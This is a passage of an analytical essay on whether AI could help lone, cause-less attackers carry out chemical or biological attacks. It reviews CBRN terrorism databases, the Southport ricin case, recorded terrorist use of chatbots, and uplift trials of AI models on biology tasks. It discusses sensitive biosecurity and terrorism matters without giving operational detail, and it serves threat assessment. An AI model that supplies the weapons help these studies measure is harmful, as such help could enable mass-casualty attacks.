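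About 84 per cent of the attacks involved a chemical, and only 28, or 10 per cent, involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that comes from a living thing but can't spread from person to person. The few nuclear events were attempts to obtain material.

These attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about two per attack, which is half the usual minimum death toll for a mass shooting. Binder could confirm deaths in only 65 of the attacks. Chemical weapons have caused the most casualties of the four types, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024).

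The number of events has been falling since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an insurgency, and all those since 2021 were in Ukraine or Russia. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, still think new technology could make a true mass-casualty attack more likely over time, but they warn governments not to exaggerate the threat.

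Islamists and ethnic nationalists account for 55 per cent of the events in the database, which has no category for nihilists. Another 60 events have an unknown ideology, but that may only mean nobody identified the attacker. More importantly, the database covers ideological violence, so its compilers leave out events with a purely personal motive unless they see some hint of an ideological cause. Someone who poisoned strangers out of hatred for everybody could easily be missing.

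### Lone actors

START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarises a talk by the researcher Lauren Pinson on the 458 events that the database then held for 1990 to 2011. Lone actors and small independent cells were behind only 14 per cent of them. About 51 per cent of their events ended in an attack, compared with 42 per cent for formal organisations. The higher rate doesn't mean that lone actors and small cells were more competent, because crude plots are easier to carry out and the police are less likely to hear about a lone actor who gives up than about an organisation whose members talk to one another.

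Pinson said that these people hardly behaved like "the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, reached a similar conclusion. Lone actors and cells had made fewer, smaller and cruder attempts than organisations, and they acted more from private motives ("narrow or solipsistic drivers") than for religious or ethnic causes. They also seemed to fit their ambitions to their abilities. If so, some might attempt more with greater abilities. Their CBRN attacks tended to get better media coverage than those of organisations, which would appeal to fame-seekers.

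START also keeps a database of individuals, which does include people with no ideology. It covers 541 identified people since 1932, 184 of whom acted alone.

| Motive | Lone actors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 136 | 74% |
| Right-wing | 12 | 7% |
| Islamist | 11 | 6% |
| Another cause | 4 | 2% |
| Unknown | 21 | 11% |

"Criminal" here covers almost any motive other than an ideology, so a nihilist would be counted with extortionists and jealous husbands. The criminal and unknown rows together contain 157 people, so at most 157 could have been nihilists, and the real number is probably far lower.

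Binder's team has begun a separate list of criminal events to find out more about these people. It has 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and individuals were responsible for 62 of them. Many of the attackers wanted to hurt an employer or a business rival and harmed the public to do so. Others didn't care whom they hurt. Binder says that a few actively wanted to cause general harm, which is the motive relevant here, but he doesn't say how many.

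The 12 lone actors who each killed five or more people killed 203 in total, or about 17 each, which is more than twice the average for the fame-seeking shooters in Lankford's study. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

So people with little schooling have sometimes killed many others with poison, without help from AI. If fame-seekers badly wanted such a weapon, more of them would probably have tried one by now. This is only modest evidence, because the 12 cases could date from any time since 1932, and some of the killers may have had special access through their work, which Binder finds is common among criminal attackers.

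### Southport

The Southport Inquiry (2026) traced the attacker's history back to 2019, when he was 13. He repeatedly took a knife to school that October. By December he had left the school, but he went back intending to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him. He couldn't get to that pupil, so he attacked another at random.

In January 2022, at 15, he began gathering what he needed to make ricin, a toxin. Two months later the police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and had at least thought about using poison. They took him home. The inquiry concluded that officers who understood his history would have arrested him, and would very probably have searched the house and discovered what he was doing.

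He went on collecting weapons for the next two years, including a bow and arrows and three machetes. On 22 July 2024, his father stopped him from taking a taxi to his old school. A week later, he went to a children's dance class and stabbed children and adults there. The police then found a crude preparation of ricin under his bed. A government scientist judged that his raw materials could have produced enough of the toxin to kill many people in certain circumstances, though he may have made much less than that.

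The inquiry stressed that the police had looked for a political, religious or racial cause and found none, as Cocker (2026) reported for the news site The Canary. The attacker had downloaded an academic article containing an al-Qaeda training manual, but he also had a large amount of material that insulted Islam. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), an official review of Prevent, also found no clear ideology behind the attack. In British terminology, he was a violence-fixated individual.

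The inquiry concluded that he had a lasting wish to do severe harm and possibly to kill. It found that violent and degrading material online had fed his fascination with violence and led him to build an arsenal that included the ricin. This explains why he wanted weapons in general, but not what he meant to do with the ricin. He pleaded guilty to making it, and he said nothing in his first police interview.

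He may have left the toxin under the bed because he didn't know how to use it or thought it wouldn't work. If so, a patient expert adviser might have made him much more dangerous. But he may simply have preferred to attack people face to face, as he had already tried to do at school, in which case better advice about poisons would have changed little. A week before the attack, he let his father pour away a container of liquid that seems to have been part of the preparation. He evidently wasn't relying on it by then, but that fits either explanation.

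His switch from poison to a knife is not unusual. Binder lists 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 of them they went on to plan a conventional attack. He thinks that many more conventional attackers may have considered a CBRN weapon first. Nobody has shown this, but it seems likely to be true of at least a few. The police found the Southport toxin only because they searched the house after a massacre, and an attacker who had merely read about poisons, or had thrown away his failed attempts, would have left much less to find.

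### Attackers who had the skill

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was far more capable than the Southport attacker and had a very different motive. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that the cult pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes. Its leader believed that an apocalypse was coming, that the cult had to bring it about, and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament.

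These strange beliefs gave the cult's members something to look forward to and a reason to keep working when things went wrong. Members also had colleagues to share the work with. A lone nihilist lacks both that motivation and that help. All 46 cult members in START's database of individuals acted as part of a group.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a biodefence scientist had sent them, and investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he worked on. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The case fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological work by people outside governments is extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access.

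Amodei notes that neither the cult nor the scientist used a contagious agent, and he thinks this was because they couldn't make or obtain one. He may be right about the cult. But if investigators were right about the scientist's motive, the scientist wanted to alarm people and had no reason to start an epidemic, even if he could have. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what someone with the same skill would do if they wanted everyone dead.

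### Would they want such a weapon?

Disturbed people may not use biological weapons even if AI makes it possible, which Amodei considers the best objection to his argument. He suggests several reasons. The work could take months, and most such people are too impatient for it. Many of them have military-style fantasies, which a disease wouldn't satisfy. The attacker might well infect himself, and he couldn't easily choose who died.

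The point about fantasies probably applies most to attackers in the true crime community, who want to be a particular kind of person, with a gun, in a school. Spreading a disease would not create that scene, and the first victims might fall ill when the attacker was nowhere near them. But this fantasy can change quickly. If one person became notorious for using a biological weapon, others would have a new model to copy.

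Impatience is also an obstacle, but a less reliable one than it seems. The Southport attacker kept adding to his weapons for more than two years, and some school attackers plan for months. However, they can enjoy planning a shooting, whereas laboratory work is mostly tedious and often fails. AI could weaken this obstacle by shortening the work and reducing failures.

The risk of infection matters less because many of these attackers are suicidal. Some might still be put off by a slow death from disease, which they could not time or control. Being unable to choose victims would deter someone who wants revenge on his classmates, but not someone who hates everyone.

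Together, these obstacles probably rule out a large majority of attackers. The rest would have to be patient, willing to die, uninterested in guns, indifferent to who their victims were, and able to escape notice for months. There may be very few such people, but no study has tried to count them.

Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and some have already used AI in non-biological attacks. Terrorists with an ideology can be very patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were. He thinks somebody will eventually want to kill as many people as possible, and that biological weapons are the obvious means. Even if that motive is extremely rare, it only has to appear once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as it becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk once millions of people have had access for a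 few years.

The example of the hijackers is a good reason to worry about biological terrorism, but it doesn't help show that nihilists are dangerous, because the hijackers had a cause. A better argument is that one attack would be enough. If the chance of a major biological attack by a nihilist were 1 per cent a year, it would be nearly 10 per cent over a decade and almost 40 per cent over 50 years. If such an attack could kill millions, that risk would justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

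But the argument can't establish that the chance is 1 per cent a year rather than a hundredth of that. If one in a hundred of the true crime community's ten or so visible attackers and plotters a year would choose a biological weapon and persist with it, there would be an attempt about once a decade; if only one in ten thousand would, there would be one about every thousand years. Ten cases a year are far too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth, and they leave out people who would act only if it were easier.

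The evidence about past attackers is mixed. Some poisoners had little education, which suggests that a lack of skill is not the main thing keeping fame-seekers from unusual weapons. But Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors fit their ambitions to their abilities, which suggests that a lack of skill does hold at least some people back. The most reasonable guess is that a large majority would keep using guns and knives whatever help AI could give them, and a small minority would switch to unusual weapons.

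### Many deaths, collapse or extinction

The choice of weapon also depends on how much destruction the attacker wants. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. These aims are largely independent of motive, so two people who hate society might want different outcomes. Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalyptic war, while Joy's mathematician wanted to end industrial civilisation, which would still leave people alive.

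Even the smallest of these aims goes well beyond what nearly all known nihilistic attackers seem to have wanted. The 250 deaths that the Colorado pair hoped for would not have threatened civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish mass-casualty terrorism from "existential terrorism", which could end humanity or cause a global collapse. A nuclear explosion in New York would usually still count as mass-casualty terrorism.

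Kallenborn and Ackerman also ask who would hear the message if everyone were dead, and answer that an attacker might be addressing God, nature or some future species. A fame-seeker, however, needs human survivors, and preferably news media and an internet, so he has a reason not to want extinction or even collapse. That reason doesn't apply to killing thousands or even millions of people, because billions would be left.

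A fame-seeking attacker also needs people to know that he did it. After a shooting, people usually learn who did it within hours. An outbreak might look natural at first, and the investigation into the anthrax letters took years. An attacker could announce himself in advance, but he would then risk arrest, or ridicule if nothing happened.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to seek extinction or collapse. Some groups want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists want to get rid of humans for the sake of other species. Strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all, could in theory imply that ending all life would be kind. Each of these treats something as valuable, whether a new world, nature or the absence of pain, so none is nihilism in the philosophical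 sense.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity, perhaps because of severe depression, trauma or a delusion. But they also argue that this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and that a group needs a belief its members can share. Lone nihilists are therefore in a weak position, because it is hard to organise a group around a simple hatred of everyone. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the overall chance of existential harm from terrorism to be extremely low in the near to medium term. That judgement depends partly on how much one person can do alone, which AI may change.

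### Which attackers would each weapon suit?

Chemical weapons would suit fame-seekers best because the harm is quick, visible and confined to a place the attacker has chosen. He could treat a chemical attack as a variation on a shooting, with the added attraction of novelty. Someone with a grudge against a workplace or school might choose a chemical for similar reasons.

Toxins suit people who want to kill particular victims, or who like the secrecy and feeling of power of owning a poison, more than people who want a public massacre. That secrecy and power may have appealed to the Southport attacker, who kept his toxin under his bed. All the biological events in Binder's criminal list involved toxins, most often ricin.

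Radiological weapons might appeal to a fame-seeker because radiation frightens people so much. In Pinson's data, only lone actors and small cells carried out radiological attacks, but there were very few, and the latest in Binder's update was in 2009. A nuclear weapon would suit anyone who wanted mass death, but nothing in the record suggests a lone person has come close to getting one.

A contagious disease would suit hardly any of the attackers described so far. A fame-seeker would lose control of the story, an avenger couldn't choose the victims, and a bored person would probably give up long before the disease was ready. It would suit someone who hates people in general, wants society or humanity to end, and doesn't need to see it happen or get the credit. Bostrom and Torres had such people in mind. AI could matter most for attackers like these, because they can't end society or humanity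 with guns and knives.

There is no clear case of a lone nihilist of this kind trying to start an epidemic. The 2025 Palm Springs bomber, who objected to people being born, held beliefs closer to that aim than most such attackers, but he attacked a single building.

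## How have attackers used AI so far?

Attackers have mostly used AI as a more convenient search engine while planning attacks with guns, knives and bombs. There are few known cases, and several of the people involved were motivated by a cause. Members of nihilistic communities also use AI, but mainly to make pictures and videos that celebrate earlier killers. None of the attacks described here clearly depended on AI.

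### How many plots have involved a chatbot?

In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, compiled cases of violent plots in Europe and North America in which terrorists or extremists got help from a chatbot. The paper examines whether AI helps people prepare attacks, so it leaves out people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda.

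The analysis mentions "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025 but examines twelve. Only the first figure has a starting date, so the twelfth plot is probably older. It may be the case of a man whom police caught at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, after he had discussed killing the Queen with a chatbot "girlfriend". The discrepancy makes little difference, since eleven plots in 22 months is one every two months across two continents.

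That is a small share of known terrorism. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone. Lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods were responsible for most of the attacks and plots. ICCT also covers North America, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly. ICCT's number is also a minimum, because investigators don't always search a suspect's chatbot history or publish what they find.

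The rule that a plot must be terrorist or extremist matters more here, because it could easily exclude a teenager who plans to shoot his classmates but has no ideology. The main database of chemical and biological plots would exclude him too. The ICCT cases are therefore useful evidence of how violent people use chatbots, but not of how many attackers without a cause do so.

Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber keep a separate database of attacks and plots in which AI helped with planning. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe people using AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and how to avoid detection, to make pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation. Refining plans in conversation differs most from using a search engine, because a chatbot can respond to a user's particular situation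 and answer follow-up questions.

### Las Vegas, Florida State and Montreal

On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier shot himself in a rented vehicle, which exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas and slightly injured seven people. Police said that he had used ChatGPT while planning. He had special forces training, so he was not the kind of unskilled loner Amodei worries about. He also had a message, and in notes that police released he called the explosion a wake-up call for a country he thought had weak leaders.

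That April, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) lists the shooting among attacks with documented use of AI, along with those in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A chatbot might have encouraged the gunman or affected his choices, but it probably did not give him the ability to kill, because firing a gun takes little instruction. He survived and prosecutors charged him with murder, so his messages may be important evidence of his intent even if they did not help him.

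Two other cases from 2025 look similar. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes one in which a 16-year-old stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using AI to draft his manifesto and prepare the attack. In the other, a man in New York threw a home-made bomb onto subway tracks and told police he had "used AI" to help make it. A suspect's statement is weak evidence of how much the AI contributed, since he may want to share the blame or seem clever.

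The newest case is the arrest of a teenager in Montreal on 21 August 2026. Canadian police acted on intelligence from the FBI, according to Rowe (2026) in *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI*. The police alleged that the teenager had used AI in the possible planning of a school attack. The investigation was at an early stage, and they had not laid charges, when Global News' *Montreal youth accused of using AI to plot school attack* appeared.

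The suspect in a planned school attack foiled by Canadian police sympathised with neo-Nazism and had threatened Muslims, Haitians and LGBTQ people, according to a police spokesman cited in Teraz.sk's Slovak news report *Kanadská polícia prekazila plánovaný útok na školu, upozornila naň FBI* (2026). On that account he had an ideological motive, though his age and choice of a school alone might have suggested that he belonged to the true crime community. Young people in these online spaces can also pick up an ideology late and hold it loosely.

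### Palm Springs and the belief that life is not worth living

The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, is the case that most resembles the feared attack by someone who hates existence itself. The bomber died and four other people were injured, but the clinic's stored embryos survived. In a criminal complaint the following month, the FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

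In the complaint, the FBI accused another man of shipping the bomber a large amount of material for the bomb. Prosecutors said the two had met in online forums for people who think nobody should be born. The accused man died in custody before trial, so no court tested the accusation. If it was true, the bomber got his materials and some of his practical help from someone who shared his beliefs, and it is hard to say what the chatbot added.

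The head of the FBI's Los Angeles office said that the bomber had "nihilistic ideations". This is fair in the everyday sense of the word, because the bomber thought life was not worth living. But he also held something like a doctrine. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, usually because they will suffer and can't consent to being born. Promortalism goes further and holds that it is better for those who already exist to die. Someone who believes either of these thinks that suffering is bad, which a philosophical nihilist would deny.

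The doctrine explains his choice of target. A fertility clinic helps create new people, which he saw as harmful. An attacker who simply hated everybody would have had no reason to choose it over a shopping centre. The FBI's category of nihilistic violent extremism fits him less well, because he objected to life rather than to society.

Antinatalism doesn't justify his attack. Most antinatalists simply don't have children, and believing that birth is a harm doesn't imply that killing people is a benefit. He may have been suicidal first and then adopted a philosophy that made his despair seem reasonable. The philosophy may also have made him more dangerous, since someone who thinks that ending life is a kindness has a reason to persist through tedious work. He is the least typical of the attackers described here, but the most relevant to the fear of a mass-casualty weapon.

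### What nihilistic communities do with AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* is the most systematic comparison between groups. Researchers including Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky produced the report with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist material online. The report compares four groups: Salafi-jihadists, the violent extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks associated with nihilistic violence (VOX-Pol, *Upcoming Webinar*, 2026).

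All four groups used AI to make and edit pictures and videos, but in different ways. Jihadists preferred symbols such as lions and horses. They mostly avoided gore, which could trigger a platform's filters, and human faces, which their religious rules forbid. The extreme right made Nazi and antisemitic images, as well as jokes about terrorists. Some pictures put a mass murderer in a silly or cute scene and added the number of people he had killed. Crude AI-generated memes were also widespread in the nihilistic communities.

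GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes users using an AI animation tool to make videos of murderers dancing, sometimes at the request of other users. School shooters are the most common subjects, including the attackers in Colorado in 1999, Connecticut in 2012 and Madison, Wisconsin, in 2024. Graphika's *Close to the Edge* reports similar content, mainly on TikTok and X, and some users moving to other AI video tools. It calls the surrounding subculture the "Edgesphere", whose members hide shocking behaviour behind irony.

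Some people who make such videos are not violent or even serious. GNET (2026) found in August that some users had made AI cartoons of fruit and vegetables that borrow the look of nihilistic or extreme-right material. A teenager might share one because it is absurd, without knowing where the style comes from.

The dancing videos could still encourage fame-seekers, because someone who wants strangers to admire him after his death can now expect them to make new videos of him at almost no cost. This might increase the number of attackers without making any of them more capable. But fans were making tributes to the Colorado pair long before AI video existed, and there is no evidence yet that the AI-made ones have led anyone to attack.

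In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) conclude that AI companies should test their models against the habits of particular groups. They say generic safeguards tend to look for obvious names and slogans, or for a narrow set of harms such as attack planning. A general filter may miss a cheerful video of a dancing killer, which contains none of these, although someone who knows the subculture will recognise him. Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs with one another and with outside researchers.

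This is a good argument about propaganda, where the meaning depends on who is talking to whom, but it applies much less to weapons that can kill thousands. Detailed help with a biological weapon is dangerous whether the user is a jihadist, a misogynist or a bored teenager, so it makes sense to test what the model can provide. Knowing the group still helps in judging which weapons its members are likely to ask about.

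### Organised use by Boko Haram

Terrorist organisations seem to have benefited much more from AI than lone attackers. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. Her study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to Ingram in *The handler was the app*.

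Former members said the groups used several well-known chatbots to plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. One man compared AI to a "human robot" and said they had used it a lot. Juelich, quoted by ADF Magazine, describes this use as "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training". *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2 December 2026) reports that the group uses AI in both combat and daily operations. ICCT reports that jihadist groups have given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

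One faction wanted its fighters to jump motorcycles over the trenches around a military base, as they had seen in a film, and asked a chatbot how. Mechanics then adapted the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and filled them with broken glass and fire. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The group later captured the base.

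If those were all the riders, more than two-thirds of them died while learning to carry out the plan. The organisation could accept those losses because it had mechanics, spare vehicles and men willing to try again after watching others die. A lone attacker who follows bad advice may not get a second attempt. This example shows how much an organisation can add to a chatbot's advice, and it would be a mistake to expect the same results from a teenager working alone.

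Interviews also have weaknesses. These men had left the groups and may have misremembered or exaggerated what they did. Juelich interviewed them more than once on average, which gave her some chance to catch contradictions. But even an honest fighter may not know whether an attack succeeded because of the AI's advice or the group's experience.

A November 2026 GNET article on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, gives another example of organised use. It discusses a weapons-development cell that Anthropic had disclosed in a misuse report two months earlier, and describes AI as a way around the need for expertise. This is closer to what Amodei fears than any of the lone-attacker cases. But the Houthis already had a missile programme, as well as territory, workshops and foreign suppliers, all of which a lone nihilist lacks.

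### New abilities or just faster work?

Sceptics in terrorism studies think that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them many new abilities. A chatbot can find and summarise information faster than a person can, but most of that information was already public. Terrorists also tend to prefer cheap, simple and reliable tools, and chatbots make mistakes. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons from the 1990s onwards but never demonstrated a serious capability, which suggests that such weapons require much more than motivation and funding.

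Wells took a similar view in September 2025. None of the public cases he reviewed seemed to involve an ability that would have been hard to get without AI. Adoption was slow even for propaganda, where AI is easiest to use. Between January and May 2025, AI-generated content appeared in only about 2 per cent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities. Organised criminals had moved faster, using AI for large-scale fraud and for cybercrime that once took more technical skill. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, still saw cybercriminals as ahead in June 2026, but thought their knowledge was starting to reach extremists, including nihilistic ones.

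Broekaert and Webber, however, saw a "notable rise" during 2025 in plots that used AI. Juelich's interviews have since shown that at least one terrorist organisation uses AI routinely. A summer 2026 report also linked AI to a deadly attack in New Delhi, outside the region that ICCT studied. According to McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the November 2025 explosion.

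These two views are compatible, because more attackers can use AI without any of them becoming more dangerous. Wells expected AI to turn up in more investigations simply because more people use it. Suppose half of all young men ask a chatbot about things they used to look up online. About half of young male attackers would then have done the same, even if AI had no effect on the number of attacks or deaths. To show that AI matters, researchers would need to find that attackers who used it succeeded more often, or attempted harder attacks, than similar attackers who did not, and a dozen cases are far too few to show this.

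In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but not to transform terrorism quickly. This seems about right for the cases so far. But two features of nihilistic attackers make the sceptical argument weaker for them than for established groups.

Some terrorists have reasons to avoid AI. A jihadist movement that values religious authority may lose respect if AI produces its messages. Nihilistic communities have no religious authority to protect and already enjoy crude, artificial-looking jokes. Their members are also young and grew up with the technology, so we should expect them to adopt AI sooner than an ageing organisation would.

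Efficiency also matters a lot to someone who gives up easily. If a plot has ten steps and a person has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning it at each one, he will finish about 11 per cent of the time. If a chatbot makes the work less frustrating and reduces that chance to 10 per cent, he will finish about 35 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool could triple the number of completed plots without telling anybody anything new. The effect would be smallest for a shooting, which has few difficult steps.

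The sceptics' evidence is also becoming dated, because the attackers of early 2025 used the chatbots of that time and later models are much more capable. Those attackers gained no new abilities from AI, which is good evidence about what has happened so far but weaker evidence about what a patient user could do now.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The completed attacks described above involved guns, knives or explosives. Some of Juelich's interviewees said their group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but as of July 2026 she described the group's use of AI as still conventional. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come, and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

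MTL Blog's *Quebec City man accused of planning a chemical attack to benefit ISIS* (2026) reported a new allegation of a chemical plot on 24 September 2026. The man is accused of acting for the Islamic State, so the case is evidence that people with a cause still want such weapons. It provides little evidence about people without a cause, and a chemical plot does not in itself show that anyone used AI.

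The Southport attacker remains the clearest example of someone without a cause who made a toxin. He began that work ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he started without the kind of chatbot people now worry about.

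## How much could AI raise an unskilled attacker's chance of success?

AI makes untrained people several times better at answering hard biology questions, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them much more likely to succeed in a laboratory. In the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it, but the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled their chance of success. Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their newest models as able to help people with little training make a biological weapon, partly as a precaution.

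### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers give to a model and often to human experts too. It measures the model's knowledge but can't measure uplift directly, because no novice takes part and nobody has to act on the answers.

In a planning exercise, participants write a plan as if they were attackers, and experts grade it. Some participants have an AI model and the others have only the internet. If researchers assign the model at random, the exercise is a randomised trial, and they can attribute a difference in grades to the AI if it is too large to be luck. A laboratory trial makes the same comparison, but participants do real laboratory work with harmless materials.

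Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against comparing the results of these methods directly. Benchmarks count correct answers, planning exercises score plans, and laboratory trials count people who produced something that worked. Someone whose plan is 80 per cent right may still have no chance of success, because one serious mistake can ruin months of work. If AI corrects the one mistake that was holding a person back, it greatly improves their chance of success even though their score barely changes.

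Ratios also don't show the attacker's original chance of success. A model that triples that chance matters a great deal if the chance was 10 per cent, and much less if it was one in a million.

### Trials with written plans

In an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. A search engine could probably have done that too, so researchers began to add comparison groups. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published the results of an exercise in which people playing attackers wrote plans with or without an AI model. Graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people with its GPT-4 model and found at most a slight improvement over the internet alone, which could have been due to chance. Both studies tested models that are now several generations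 old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

In Anthropic's 2025 trials, by contrast, participants who had AI did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon than those who didn't. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, according to the model's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out, from these trials and other tests, a level of danger for which its own policy required them. These trials seem to be the basis for Amodei's statement in his January 2026 essay that AI might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

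That statement claims more than a planning exercise can show. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from a later virology trial that show why. Participants without AI scored 0.27 on average, while those with a version of the model that could work as an agent scored 0.68, about 2.5 times as high. But people using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. If a critical failure is a mistake that would stop the plan from working, the typical plan in both groups was far from working.

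The true effect on success could be much smaller or much larger than the scores suggest. If critical failures were scattered at random across the plans, about 1.4 per cent of plans made with Mythos Preview would contain none, compared with 0.14 per cent of those made with Opus 4.6. The newer model would have produced ten times as many workable plans, although nearly all its plans would still have failed. Weaker participants probably made more than their share of the critical failures, so the percentage of plans without any may be higher than this calculation implies.

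### Novices at a computer

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested novices on harder material. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, compared with 57 in theirs. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 who could program did longer computing tasks, each either only with AI or only without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

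With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is large, but novices with AI were still wrong about five times in six.

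On three of the four tests with expert results, novices using AI did better than the experts. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants already had experience testing AI models or writing prompts for them.

On one task, AI gave no benefit: novices scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. They had all been given the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find the right source. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, which may also explain the result.

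The novices' overconfidence is a bigger problem for anyone who plans to rely on AI. When novices using AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for equally certain novices without it. An attacker working alone has nobody to tell him when he is wrong, and in a laboratory he might find out only after weeks of wasted work.

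### The laboratory trial

The research group Active Site ran the best test so far of whether such answers help people do physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group, which had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

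Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

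The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 19 per cent would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weaker evidence against Amodei's "double or triple" than the result alone suggests.

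Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, about six days sooner than the internet group, where 55 per cent succeeded. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A tripling on a typical task therefore looks unlikely, at least with those models and in that amount of time.

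The measured benefit shrinks as the work gets closer to a real laboratory:

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions and computing tasks | About 5% correct | About 17% correct |
| Virology planning exercise | Average score of 0.27 | Average score of 0.68 |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 55% succeeded | 69% succeeded |
| Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |

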